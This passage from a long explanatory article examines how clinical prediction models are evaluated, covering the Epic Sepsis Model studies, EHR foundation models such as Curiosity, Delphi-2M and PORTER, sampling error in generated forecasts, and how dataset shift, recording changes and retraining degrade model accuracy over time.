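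Curiosity did better in other comparisons in the study. The team tested whether it could tell apart nine diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts in the year before diagnosis, and in all nine groups of patients it flagged the correct disease most often. The task-specific models did poorly, but the team had trained them to find each disease in a much wider pool of patients, which is a different skill from telling similar diseases apart. Even Curiosity ranked acute pancreatitis hardly better than chance until the day of diagnosis, as one would expect for a disease that comes on suddenly.

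Results from a test set also may not carry over to a ward. For the flare-up tasks, the team could add patients until at least 500 of about 5,000 had the event. Changing the event rate this way doesn't affect the AUROC, which compares patients in pairs, but it does change the share of alerts that are right. Suppose a model flags 60% of patients who will have a flare-up and 10% of those who won't. If one patient in ten has a flare-up, 40% of its alerts are right, but if the true rate is one in fifty, only 11% are.

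### Clinically defined tasks and simple baselines

Epic's staff built the model, chose the tasks and ran the tests, with colleagues at Microsoft and Yale. A more independent study from Columbia University, *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025), compared six models on a benchmark first known as FoMoH. Its 14 tasks are to predict death in hospital, readmission, a stay of more than a week, and 11 diseases, including stroke, type 2 diabetes and a form of leukaemia.

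For each disease, the team used clinically validated definitions to write rules for who has it and who is at risk. The test includes only patients at risk, which removes the easy comparisons that gave the age-only model its score of 0.76. The team also kept the real proportion of cases in each task.

They trained each model from scratch on the records of about 6.7 million Columbia patients, and again on MIMIC-IV. A logistic regression then turned each model's representation of a patient into a forecast. The baselines had no pretraining. They were logistic regressions or decision trees that took a patient's age and counts of recorded events as input, and some also took simple summaries of values over different periods. The table gives average ranks at Columbia, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Fairness here means a small difference in performance between groups defined by sex, race or how much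 care they use.

| Model | Ranking patients (AUROC) | Calibration | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | 1.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| CEHR-GPT | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Best simple baseline | 3.6 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama design, trained on codes | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Mamba design, trained on codes | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| CEHR-BERT | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| CORE-BEHRT | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Only two of the six foundation models ranked patients better than the best baseline on average. MOTOR did so most clearly, but its calibration was among the worst. A hospital might therefore prefer MOTOR for choosing the 50 highest-risk patients to call, but perhaps not for telling a patient her risk. But average ranks don't show how large the differences are, and Jeanselme and colleagues note that the calibration gaps were small with 100,000 labelled examples.

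With only 100 labelled patients, the best foundation model usually beat the best baseline, though its lead often shrank as labels were added. But pretraining gave little advantage for conditions that affect fewer than 1% of patients, such as ischaemic stroke, and retraining the whole network on labelled cases did not reliably fix this. A model trained at Stanford also did worse at Columbia than both the locally trained version and the baseline.

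These results give buyers reason for caution, but they don't contradict Epic's. The six models have about 120 million parameters each, while the largest Curiosity model has a billion, and the team tested the models' representations rather than their simulated futures.

### Old diagnoses that count as predictions

Developers often test a model by having it predict the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. Many of these diagnoses are already in the record, because clinicians re-enter chronic diseases such as diabetes visit after visit.

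Suppose 100 visits produce 400 diagnoses, 300 of them old. A rule that copies every old diagnosis finds 75% of the total without predicting anything. A model that finds 290 old diagnoses and 30 new ones scores 80%, five points above the rule, even though it misses 70 of the 100 new diagnoses, which are the ones a doctor would want to hear about.

Developers can guard against this by comparing the model with the copying rule, scoring new diagnoses separately, or both. Waxler and colleagues compared the visits Curiosity generated with the patient's past events. Curiosity predicted more of the events that occurred at the same rate of false ones, so it must have added some events that were new to the patient and dropped some that did not recur. The team's first-diagnosis tasks address the problem more directly because they exclude repeats.

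Even the first diagnosis of a disease in a patient's record may not be when she was first diagnosed. Cosmos lacks records from health systems outside its network, so a patient who has had diabetes for ten years can first appear in the data with no diabetes code. If her new clinic orders insulin and enters the diagnosis a week later, a model that predicts diabetes from the insulin order will appear to have predicted a new disease.

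### Entries that give away the ending

When a hospital patient is dying, staff may stop routine blood tests, order morphine and record a decision to give comfort care only. A model given the records of the full stay can predict death almost perfectly from such entries, but the forecast is useless because the staff who made the entries already knew the patient was dying.

Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the time of prediction independently of the outcome. Jeanselme and colleagues make their prediction of death 48 hours after admission, using only earlier entries and only patients still in hospital. FlatASCEND also used a 48-hour limit. A cut-off 24 hours before death would not work as well, because survivors have no such moment. Researchers would have to choose the survivors' cut-off in some other way, and the model could learn to distinguish the two kinds of cut-off.

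A fixed cut-off fails if entries have the wrong timestamps. In Waxler and colleagues' test of predicting how long patients stay in hospital, every model received the record up to admission plus the documented primary diagnosis, which doctors may not know when the patient arrives. The comparison between models is still fair because they all had the diagnosis, but their errors could be larger in real use.

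### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model to warn of sepsis, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. It is a logistic regression, not a foundation model, but it reads the same kind of record. No forecaster of this kind has a better documented history of misleading scores. Epic built and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

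In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by criteria close to those of American health agencies. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The two parties had measured different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Antibiotics were also among its inputs, so a doctor's order could both raise the score and help define the outcome.

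At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of all hospitalisations, and the model flagged 843 of these and missed 1,709. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, and most of those had already received timely antibiotics. The other 183 were treated late. They are the best argument for the model, because an alert might have helped them, but staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to reach each one.

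This test still counted scores from the hours between a doctor first suspecting sepsis and the patient meeting the formal criteria. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) removed those hours in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and searched each record for the first order that suggested a doctor suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. The team then scored the same model in three ways.

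| Scores counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only before the criteria and the first suspicious order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model looks good in the top row, but that row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The bottom row matters to a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis, and there the model did no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.53 when the team removed only the scores that followed a blood culture order, and 0.61 when they removed only those that followed an order for fluids. Doctors order blood cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so the model seems to have depended heavily on that suspicion.

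Label leakage explains only part of the fall in AUROC to below 0.5. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, so their records contained little when clinicians first acted. The team also represented each stay by its highest score in the permitted period. A patient with sepsis might have only a few scores from before the first order, while a patient who never had such an order could accumulate scores for days and reach a higher maximum by chance.

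As a control, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Under the same restriction, its performance fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so neither could help much before clinicians acted. Roughly 0.09 of the fall for Epic's model therefore came from having earlier and thinner data, and roughly 0.06 from losing data that reflected what clinicians had done.

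Epic disputed the conclusion. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model under different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. Both findings could be true, because a model that ranks patients badly may still help if its alerts make staff look again at someone they had overlooked. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so it can't show whether the alerts help in this way.

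### A better model, and two ways to score it

In 2022 Epic released a second version, built from decision trees, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell by no more than 0.03 at any site when the team counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The results give some reassurance about the new version, which outperformed the old one at every site in the kind of test that had revealed the old one's weaknesses.

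Most alerts were still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many or far too few alerts. Accuracy was lowest at the two sites whose only hospital was a large academic referral centre, where sepsis was also more common. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern for the first version across nine hospitals.

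The live alerts could also have influenced the result. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as septic only if someone orders both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, it helps create the outcome it predicted. The team checked for this and found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched models. However, all four hospitals had already used the old model's alerts, so any effect common to both versions would not show up.

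A model that scores well for each stay can also perform poorly hour by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version both ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations, at three hospitals around Boston where staff could not see the results. They first took one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest at any time. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. Then, for every hour of each stay, they took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting the alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

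Tuttle and colleagues argue that the single number makes the model look better than it is. It leaves out false alarms from earlier in the stays of patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave quickly, half of them within five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. The direction of the error depends on which patients are observed longest. At Michigan, where Kamran and colleagues studied only admitted patients, those without sepsis stayed for days, and using a single number probably lowered the model's score.

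The size of the gap varies too. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Their sites had tuned the model to local records, while the Boston team used the standard version.

Neither method shows how much warning is enough. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. In Boston, the typical correct alert came two hours before that point. If the eight cases are representative, such an alert would come about five hours after many clinicians would have wanted to start treatment.

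### Chance in a sampled forecast

The sepsis models calculate each score directly, whereas a forecast from a generator such as Curiosity also contains sampling error. For a true model probability *p* and *n* runs:

> standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)
>
> chance that no run contains the event = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an event has a 2% probability in each run, the standard error of the estimate from 20 runs is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 20), or 3.1 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. The chance that the event occurs in none of the runs is 0.98²⁰, or 67%.

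| Model probability of 2% | 20 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 3.1 points | 0.44 points |
| Chance of a forecast of zero | 67% | About 1 in 600 million |
| Smallest possible forecast above zero | 5% | 0.1% |

Suppose a hospital has many such patients and the model is exactly right about all of them. With 20 runs per patient, 67% of patients get a forecast of 0%, 27% get 5%, and 6% get 10% or more. The forecasts average 2%, which is the true risk, so a manager who only needs the expected number of cases can rely on them. But a doctor can't rely on them for individual patients, because they differ only by chance. A calibration plot would also mislead, since 2% of the patients in every group would have the event, including the group with a forecast of zero.

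Using few runs also makes the ranking of patients less reliable. Suppose the model's probability is 6% for one patient and 2% for another. With 20 runs each, the estimates put the two patients in the right order 57% of the time, tie them 31% of the time and reverse them 12% of the time. With 1,000 runs each, the estimates reverse the order only a few times in a million.

Ties at zero probably account for part of Curiosity's weak result on first diagnoses. Each of those diseases affected fewer than 1.5% of patients, and the team used 60 runs per patient. A patient with a 0.5% chance of being diagnosed would get a forecast of zero 74% of the time and tie with everyone else at zero. Curiosity did better than the task-specific models on all six diseases when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends mainly on the patients with the highest forecasts and is less affected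 by these ties. Waxler and colleagues also suspect that more runs would help. They found that performance on these tasks was particularly sensitive to the number of runs, although gains on the tasks they examined tended to flatten from about 64 runs.

A thousand runs take 50 times as much computing as 20. If developers know a question in advance, they can avoid the repeated runs by training the model further to give that one probability directly, but the hospital then can't ask about other outcomes without new training. More runs bring the forecast closer to the model's own probability, but they don't correct that probability if it is wrong for a patient.

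### From accuracy to benefit

Most published tests measure only accuracy. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (2023), a review by Wornow and colleagues, concludes that the usual evaluation tasks give little evidence of the benefits that developers promise health systems. A perfect forecast of death from an untreatable cancer may not help the patient live longer, while a mediocre sepsis alert could save a patient whom busy staff had overlooked. A forecast's value depends on what staff do in response and on the drawbacks of that response. Six false alerts for each true one may be tolerable if each alert sends a nurse to the bedside, but they are harder to justify if each leads to a course of antibiotics.

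The direct way to find out whether forecasts help patients is to compare similar patients treated with and without them, preferably by assigning the alerts at random. A well-tested model was in use at 731 hospitals in August 2025, but Wong and colleagues did not design its largest evaluation to measure deaths, so that evaluation does not show whether the forecasts prevent them.

An average also hides which patients the errors affect. In the Boston study, the single alert threshold caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34, although the younger group had just 54 cases. The model also falsely flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis, but fewer than 1% of the younger ones. Whether this is unfair depends partly on how much harm a missed case does at each age, which the test could not measure. Jeanselme and colleagues found smaller gaps between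 groups with foundation models, which is encouraging. But race is missing from most of Columbia's records, and they warn against assuming that the result holds for other groups.

Patient records are an imperfect standard for judging forecasts. If treatment prevents a death, a forecast that correctly warned of it looks wrong. If a patient has a heart attack in a hospital outside the network, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. The sepsis studies have a more troubling version of this problem, because they count a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model flagged a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, the test would count the correct alert as a mistake.

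## When the records change and the model does not

Tests against past outcomes show how well a model performed on records from that period. Later records may differ, which is called dataset shift, and how much the shift matters depends on which part of the data has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* stand for the patient's record and *y* for the outcome, such as death in hospital. The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) gives the frequency of every combination of record and outcome, and it factors in two ways:

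> *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*)

The usual names for shifts follow from these factors.

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *p*(*x*), the mix of records | *p*(*y* given *x*) | A hospital opens a ward for the elderly |
| Label shift | *p*(*y*), how common the outcome is | *p*(*x* given *y*) | A flu wave doubles the number of cases, with the usual symptoms |
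| Concept shift | *p*(*y* given *x*), the risk for a given record | Possibly *p*(*x*) | A better treatment halves deaths among similar patients |

Covariate shift makes forecasts worse overall only if the model is wrong about some kinds of patient. A model that learned from few elderly patients may be wrong about them, and those errors become common in the new ward. Label shift is simple to correct if someone knows the outcome's new frequency. When an outcome goes from 10% to 20% of patients, its odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. The odds in every forecast should rise by the same factor, so a forecast of 15% becomes 28%. Concept shift has no such general correction, because the old records don't show the new relationship between a patient's record and the outcome.

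### The same disease, recorded differently

Coded records can also shift when nobody's health has changed. Suppose 100 people in every 1,000 have a disease, and nobody else is given its code. Clinicians used to enter the code for 60% of those 100 people but now enter it for 90%.

| Per 1,000 people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Have the disease and the code | 60 | 90 |
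| Have the disease but no code | 40 | 10 |
| Have no code | 940 | 910 |
| Chance of disease for someone with no code | 40/940 = 4.3% | 10/910 = 1.1% |

The coded prevalence rises from 6% to 9%. A model that learned from the earlier records will still treat people without the code as if 4.3% of them had the disease, which is nearly four times the true share.

The code may also come to indicate a milder condition on average. If the 60 patients who always got the code have a 20% yearly risk of some complication, and the 30 newly coded patients have 8%, the average among coded patients falls to 16%, but the old model would still use 20%.

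A clinician who glanced at the tokens would notice none of this, because every code is valid, every record is plausible, and a person with an unrecorded disease looks just like a person without it. Counting the tokens across all patients would show the rise from 6% to 9%, but not its cause. The count would also be 9% if recording had stayed at 60% and the true prevalence had risen to 15%. In that case, 60 of every 910 patients without a code would have the disease, or 6.6%. So the same count could mean that the risk for a patient without a code has fallen to 1.1% or risen to 6.6%. Finding out which would require examining a sample of patients by a method that doesn't depend on the codes.

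American insurers and hospitals are having roughly this argument about money. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, estimates that AI-assisted coding added $942 million to its members' costs through 2025. *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery, which software can sometimes derive from a single laboratory value. The insurers found no matching change in care. The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacks context. The insurers are not neutral either, because they pay the bills.

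The change could still be an improvement in the records. AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note, also seem to raise the intensity of billing. A commentator in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* suggests that doctors had been under-coding their visits before, which would resemble the move from 60% to 90%. UCSF, whose researchers studied scribes in one health system, leaves open whether the gains reflect more services or different coding. A forecaster has a problem in either case. If hospitals now code mild anaemia that they used to ignore, the token for anaemia no longer indicates the level of risk the model learned for it.

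### New codes, new names and old boundaries

American hospitals switched from the ninth version of the International Classification of Diseases to the tenth in October 2015, increasing the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* found that prediction had been getting slightly worse over the years and then worsened sharply at the switch. A change of software can have the same effect. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) describes how a new record system at the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases put every clinical measurement into new tables under new names. When the researchers grouped the raw entries by clinical concept, such as all the variables that record heart rate, AUROC fell across the change by only 0.06 for predicting death and 0.03 for predicting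 long stays.

A model can also encounter unfamiliar names at the hospital where it was trained, because developers often train on a research database with standardised names, while the live system uses local ones. *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of the records at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The research version had 19,686 different event descriptions, the local version had 523,724, and only two appeared in both.

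When an ordinary model with a fixed vocabulary was moved from SickKids to MIMIC, it had no token for 69% of the events, and the software dropped them. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports almost the same figure for a similar transfer, and more than 85% for events that consist of a code alone. The model still produces a forecast from the remaining events, and nothing in the forecast reveals the loss. The AUROC doesn't reveal much of it either. The fixed-vocabulary model averaged 0.810 on MIMIC, compared with 0.848 for a model trained there. Records are repetitive, so the remaining third may carry much of the same information, and a classifier fitted to MIMIC patients on top of the model could make up for part of the loss. Counting dropped events is a far more sensitive check, and it requires no outcome data and very little computing.

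Changes in laboratory values are harder to count because they don't produce unknown tokens. The 58-year-old woman with the foot ulcer had a creatinine of 1.4, in the eighth decile. Suppose the boundary with the ninth decile is 1.5, and the laboratory buys a machine that reads 10% higher. The same blood now gives 1.54 and the token Q9, so the model receives a record of worse kidney function even though her kidneys haven't changed.

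PORTER avoids fixed deciles in its input by measuring where a result falls in the laboratory's own normal range:

> scaled value = (result − lower limit) ÷ (upper limit − lower limit)

With a normal range of 0.6–1.1, her result of 1.4 becomes 1.6, where anything above 1 is abnormally high. If the laboratory updates the range to 0.66–1.21 when it updates the machine, a result of 1.54 also becomes 1.6. This works only if the laboratory supplies a range and keeps it up to date.

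### A British model on Danish records

Shmatko and colleagues tested Delphi-2M, which was trained on UK Biobank data, on the registry records of 1.93 million Danes without adjusting its weights. Its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for later events in UK Biobank. It predicted mostly the same diseases well in both countries, with a correlation of 0.76.

This is good evidence that diseases follow each other in a similar order in the two countries. But the team first made the records match. They converted pre-1995 Danish diagnoses from an older coding system, shortened all the codes to the same level of detail, kept only the first occurrence of each disease, and removed codes that UK Biobank lacked. The small drop therefore shows how well the model works on another population after people have translated the records, not how well it would work on raw records from a Danish hospital.

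The same study found that Delphi-2M's predictions depend on where the data came from. UK Biobank combines diagnoses from participants' own reports, family doctors, hospitals and registries, and some of these sources are missing for some people and periods. Delphi-2M learned these gaps along with the diseases. For diseases recorded only in hospitals, it predicts rates that are on average ten times higher in people who already have another hospital diagnosis. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia (blood poisoning) diagnoses, and the model predicts a rate eight times higher in people with any other hospital data.

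This is partly sound medicine, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But it also partly reflects gaps in the database, because a person whose hospital records are missing will appear never to get septicaemia, however ill they become. If a health service used the model and then linked everyone's hospital files, a patient with one old hospital diagnosis could see her forecast risk of septicaemia rise severalfold overnight.

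The Danish test was poorly suited to revealing this. Denmark's diagnoses came from a national register of hospital patients, so almost everyone with a recorded history had a hospital history. If hospital histories inflated all the forecasts by the same factor, the ranking of patients would not change, and neither would the AUROC.

### Detecting a shift before the outcomes arrive

A hospital can always wait for outcomes and see whether its forecasts were right, but a diagnosis may take weeks to confirm and a two-year forecast takes two years. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried to do without them. They used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Their method works like this:

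1. Train a model on one group of patients, the source. Theirs predicted death in hospital within two weeks from 91 kinds of data, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging.
2. Run the model on other source patients and on the new patients, the target. This reduces each patient's record to a forecast.
3. Use a statistical test to compare the two collections of forecasts.
4. Repeat the test with larger samples, to see how many patients it takes to detect a difference.
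5. For continuous monitoring, run the test every day on the most recent 14 days.

Nothing after the first step requires knowing who died. The test is called maximum mean discrepancy, and it compares how similar forecasts are within each group and between the groups:

> MMD² = average *k*(old, old′) + average *k*(new, new′) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

Here *k* measures similarity. A common choice is exp(−(*a* − *b*)² ÷ 2*s*²), which is 1 for identical forecasts and close to 0 for distant ones. If every old forecast were 10%, every new one 30% and *s* 10 points, the similarity between an old forecast and a new one would be *e*⁻², or 0.135, and MMD² would be 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.73. If the two groups had the same distribution of forecasts, MMD² would differ from 0 only by chance. Software can test whether a value is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the patients between the groups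 many times and recomputing MMD² each time.

The detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded to a much more sensitive troponin test. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered tests for BNP (a sign of heart failure) and D-dimer (a sign of blood clots), and the detector found a shift in both cases. It found no shift when the team pooled the whole pandemic period, but with a 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

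A test on forecasts can't detect every kind of shift, because forecasts depend only on the records. If a new treatment halves deaths but the records before treatment look the same, the distribution of forecasts won't change and the test will miss the shift. No method that uses only the inputs can detect this kind of change, called pure concept shift. A change in recording does alter the inputs, so it may set off the alarm, but the alarm won't show whether recording improved or disease increased.

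### Which shifts do harm

Many of the differences such a test finds don't matter. If a hospital starts to admit more young adults, its forecasts will change as a group, but each one may still be right. In a sample of a million patients, the test will find almost any difference significant, even a trivial one. To find out whether a shift does harm, someone has to compare forecasts with outcomes for at least some of the new patients.

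Subasri and colleagues did this afterwards and found that the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 following the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing. For patients with diseases of the nervous system, it fell by 0.26 after the BNP change. Moving a model between types of hospital can also cause harm in only one direction. Models from academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals without a detectable shift, but models from community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones.

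Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, asked whether changes in the data alone could predict changes in performance. They took 239,246 admissions from MIMIC-IV between 2008 and 2019, grouped the old and new diagnosis codes into shared chapters, and measured how much the distribution of records differed between each pair of years. They also trained a model on each year to predict death in hospital and tested it on all twelve. In both analyses, the years fell into two blocks, before and after the new coding system, and models did best on years from their own block. The share of patients who died was steady, so label shift does not explain the split. The split remained even though the codes had been grouped into shared chapters, which suggests that translating codes is not enough when clinicians also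 start to use them differently.

The *p*-values were mostly between 0.02 and 0.03, but the match is weaker evidence than they imply. The analyses cover only twelve years, and neighbouring years resemble each other, so any lasting change would tend to split both analyses into an early and a late block. MIMIC also disguises its dates, so the year of each admission is uncertain by one year. The models were random forests and boosted trees, and a foundation model might react differently. Still, the coding change is a known cause that occurred at about the right time, and the result agrees with the sharp drop that others found in October 2015.

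Engineers could also monitor an EHR generator in a way that neither study tried. The event it is trying to predict usually arrives soon, so they could track the average surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each event that occurred. An event with a probability of 1/4 counts as 2 bits and one with 1/8 as 3 bits. A sudden rise in the average would show that records have stopped following the patterns the model learned. Harmless changes would also raise it, such as a new brand of the same drug with its own code.

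### Retraining when the alarm goes off

The Toronto team also simulated a hospital that retrains its model whenever the detector finds a shift, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. With the best settings, the detector tested 1,000 admissions at a time and required a *p*-value below 0.01, and the hospital updated the model on the previous 60 days of records. Longer training on the new data made the model lose older patterns that were still useful.

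The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports that during the pandemic this method raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a model left unchanged. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, but the paper reports scores of 0.75 to 0.87 for it across groups of diseases. The 0.44 figure may be a misprint, so the claim that retraining helped is more credible than the reported size of the improvement.

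Retraining also weakens other kinds of oversight. Tests of the old model don't automatically apply to the new one. Subasri and colleagues note that regulation does not yet clearly define which parts of such a system may change after authorisation. With an encoder, a hospital could limit the problem by refitting the small classifier for one question and leaving the foundation model unchanged, but that won't help if the encoder has no token for a new drug.

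### Decay in systems already in use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how models age. It followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds. System A predicted deterioration on the wards, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D predicted bad outcomes from scans. None was an EHR foundation model, but A, B and C used structured records.

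The table includes the calibration slope, which shows whether forecasts are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, relative to the average.

| System | AUROC: validation, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
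| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D, scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the AUROC hardly changed for six months, although calibration was already failing. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed that the wrong number of patients were crossing the alert threshold.

Kopanitsa then found that the decline had little connection with changes in patients' demographics. It had a much stronger connection with missing inputs and late data, especially in A and B, where recent vital signs and pending laboratory results were increasingly absent when the model ran. These signals are available when the model makes its forecast, whereas outcomes took one to three days for system A and two to eight weeks for C. Hospitals could plot them on the control charts they already use for other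 processes. The study comes from one organisation and one author, and an association over time doesn't prove that missing data caused the decay, but checking whether the inputs have arrived takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

There is less evidence on foundation models. In *DT-Transformer*, Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026) trained a model of Delphi-2M's design on the records of 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system with 11 hospitals. Its median AUROC was 0.871 for the next new diagnosis, typically 42 days away. When they gave it records up to the end of 2022 and had it predict first diagnoses in 2024, the median fell to 0.713. Most of that drop probably comes from predicting further ahead, because the median also fell with distance on patients held out from the original period, to just above 0.70 at three years. The test therefore can't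 establish whether changes in the records over those two years made the model much less accurate.

### Whether pretraining protects a model

A foundation model might stay accurate longer than a model built for one task, because it learns how thousands of codes relate. If doctors replace one drug with a similar one, a simple model that counts the first drug loses a predictor, while a foundation model may have learned to treat the two alike.

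In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at Stanford with CLMBR, an early encoder. They trained it and a count-based regression on patients from 2009 to 2012, then evaluated both on later patients, up to 2021. On the tasks where performance declined, AUROC fell after five to nine years by an average of 3% for the transformer version of CLMBR and 7% for the regression. For admission to intensive care, the falls were 3.3% and 8.0%. For readmission within 30 days, CLMBR declined more than the regression, by 7.3% compared with 4.4%. The results for calibration were mixed. Pretraining therefore slowed the loss of ranking ability on some tasks, but it did not reliably preserve the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, which failed first in Kopanitsa's systems.

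Moving a model between hospitals is a related test. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) reports that, in recent work, pretrained models keep useful performance at new sites, though matching the vocabularies remains a central problem. PORTER is an attempt to solve this problem. It replaces each event's token with a text description, which a small biomedical language model turns into a list of numbers. Two names for the same test should then give similar numbers, even if one of them wasn't in PORTER's training data. The table shows PORTER's average AUROC.

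| Test | PORTER | Fixed vocabulary | Model trained on the target records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SickKids, familiar names | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| SickKids, same patients with local names | 0.848 | Could not run | 0.873 |
| MIMIC | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.848 |

The middle row best isolates the effect of vocabulary, because the patients, outcomes and dates are identical and only the names differ. When Guo and colleagues replaced the meaningful list of numbers for each description with a random one, the score in that row fell to 0.780, so the meaning of the words helps. They say PORTER recovered 97.1% of the AUROC of a model trained on the local names. Measured from 0.5, the score for guessing, it recovered about 93%. PORTER itself needed no retraining, but the team fitted a new classifier for each task on patients with known outcomes from the target records, so a hospital would still need such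 patients.

Reading descriptions also does not correct for changes in how clinicians record conditions. The description "Type 2 diabetes" produces the same numbers whether clinicians record the diagnosis for 60% of the people who have the disease or for 90%.

### When the model changes its own data

The model itself causes some of the change in the records. When its alerts save patients and it is then retrained on the results, the model learns that such patients are safe. Over several rounds of retraining, its forecasts can swing back and forth. For example, a hospital might send alerts when the forecast risk of death is above 15%, for a group of patients whose risk is 20% without extra care and 10% with it. A forecast of 20% triggers alerts, the patients get extra care, and 10% of them die. If the model is retrained on those records, it forecasts 10% and sends no alerts, so the death rate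 returns to 20% and the next retraining raises the forecast again.

| Version of the model | Forecast | Alert? | Deaths that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | Yes | 10% |
| Second, retrained on those records | 10% | No | 20% |
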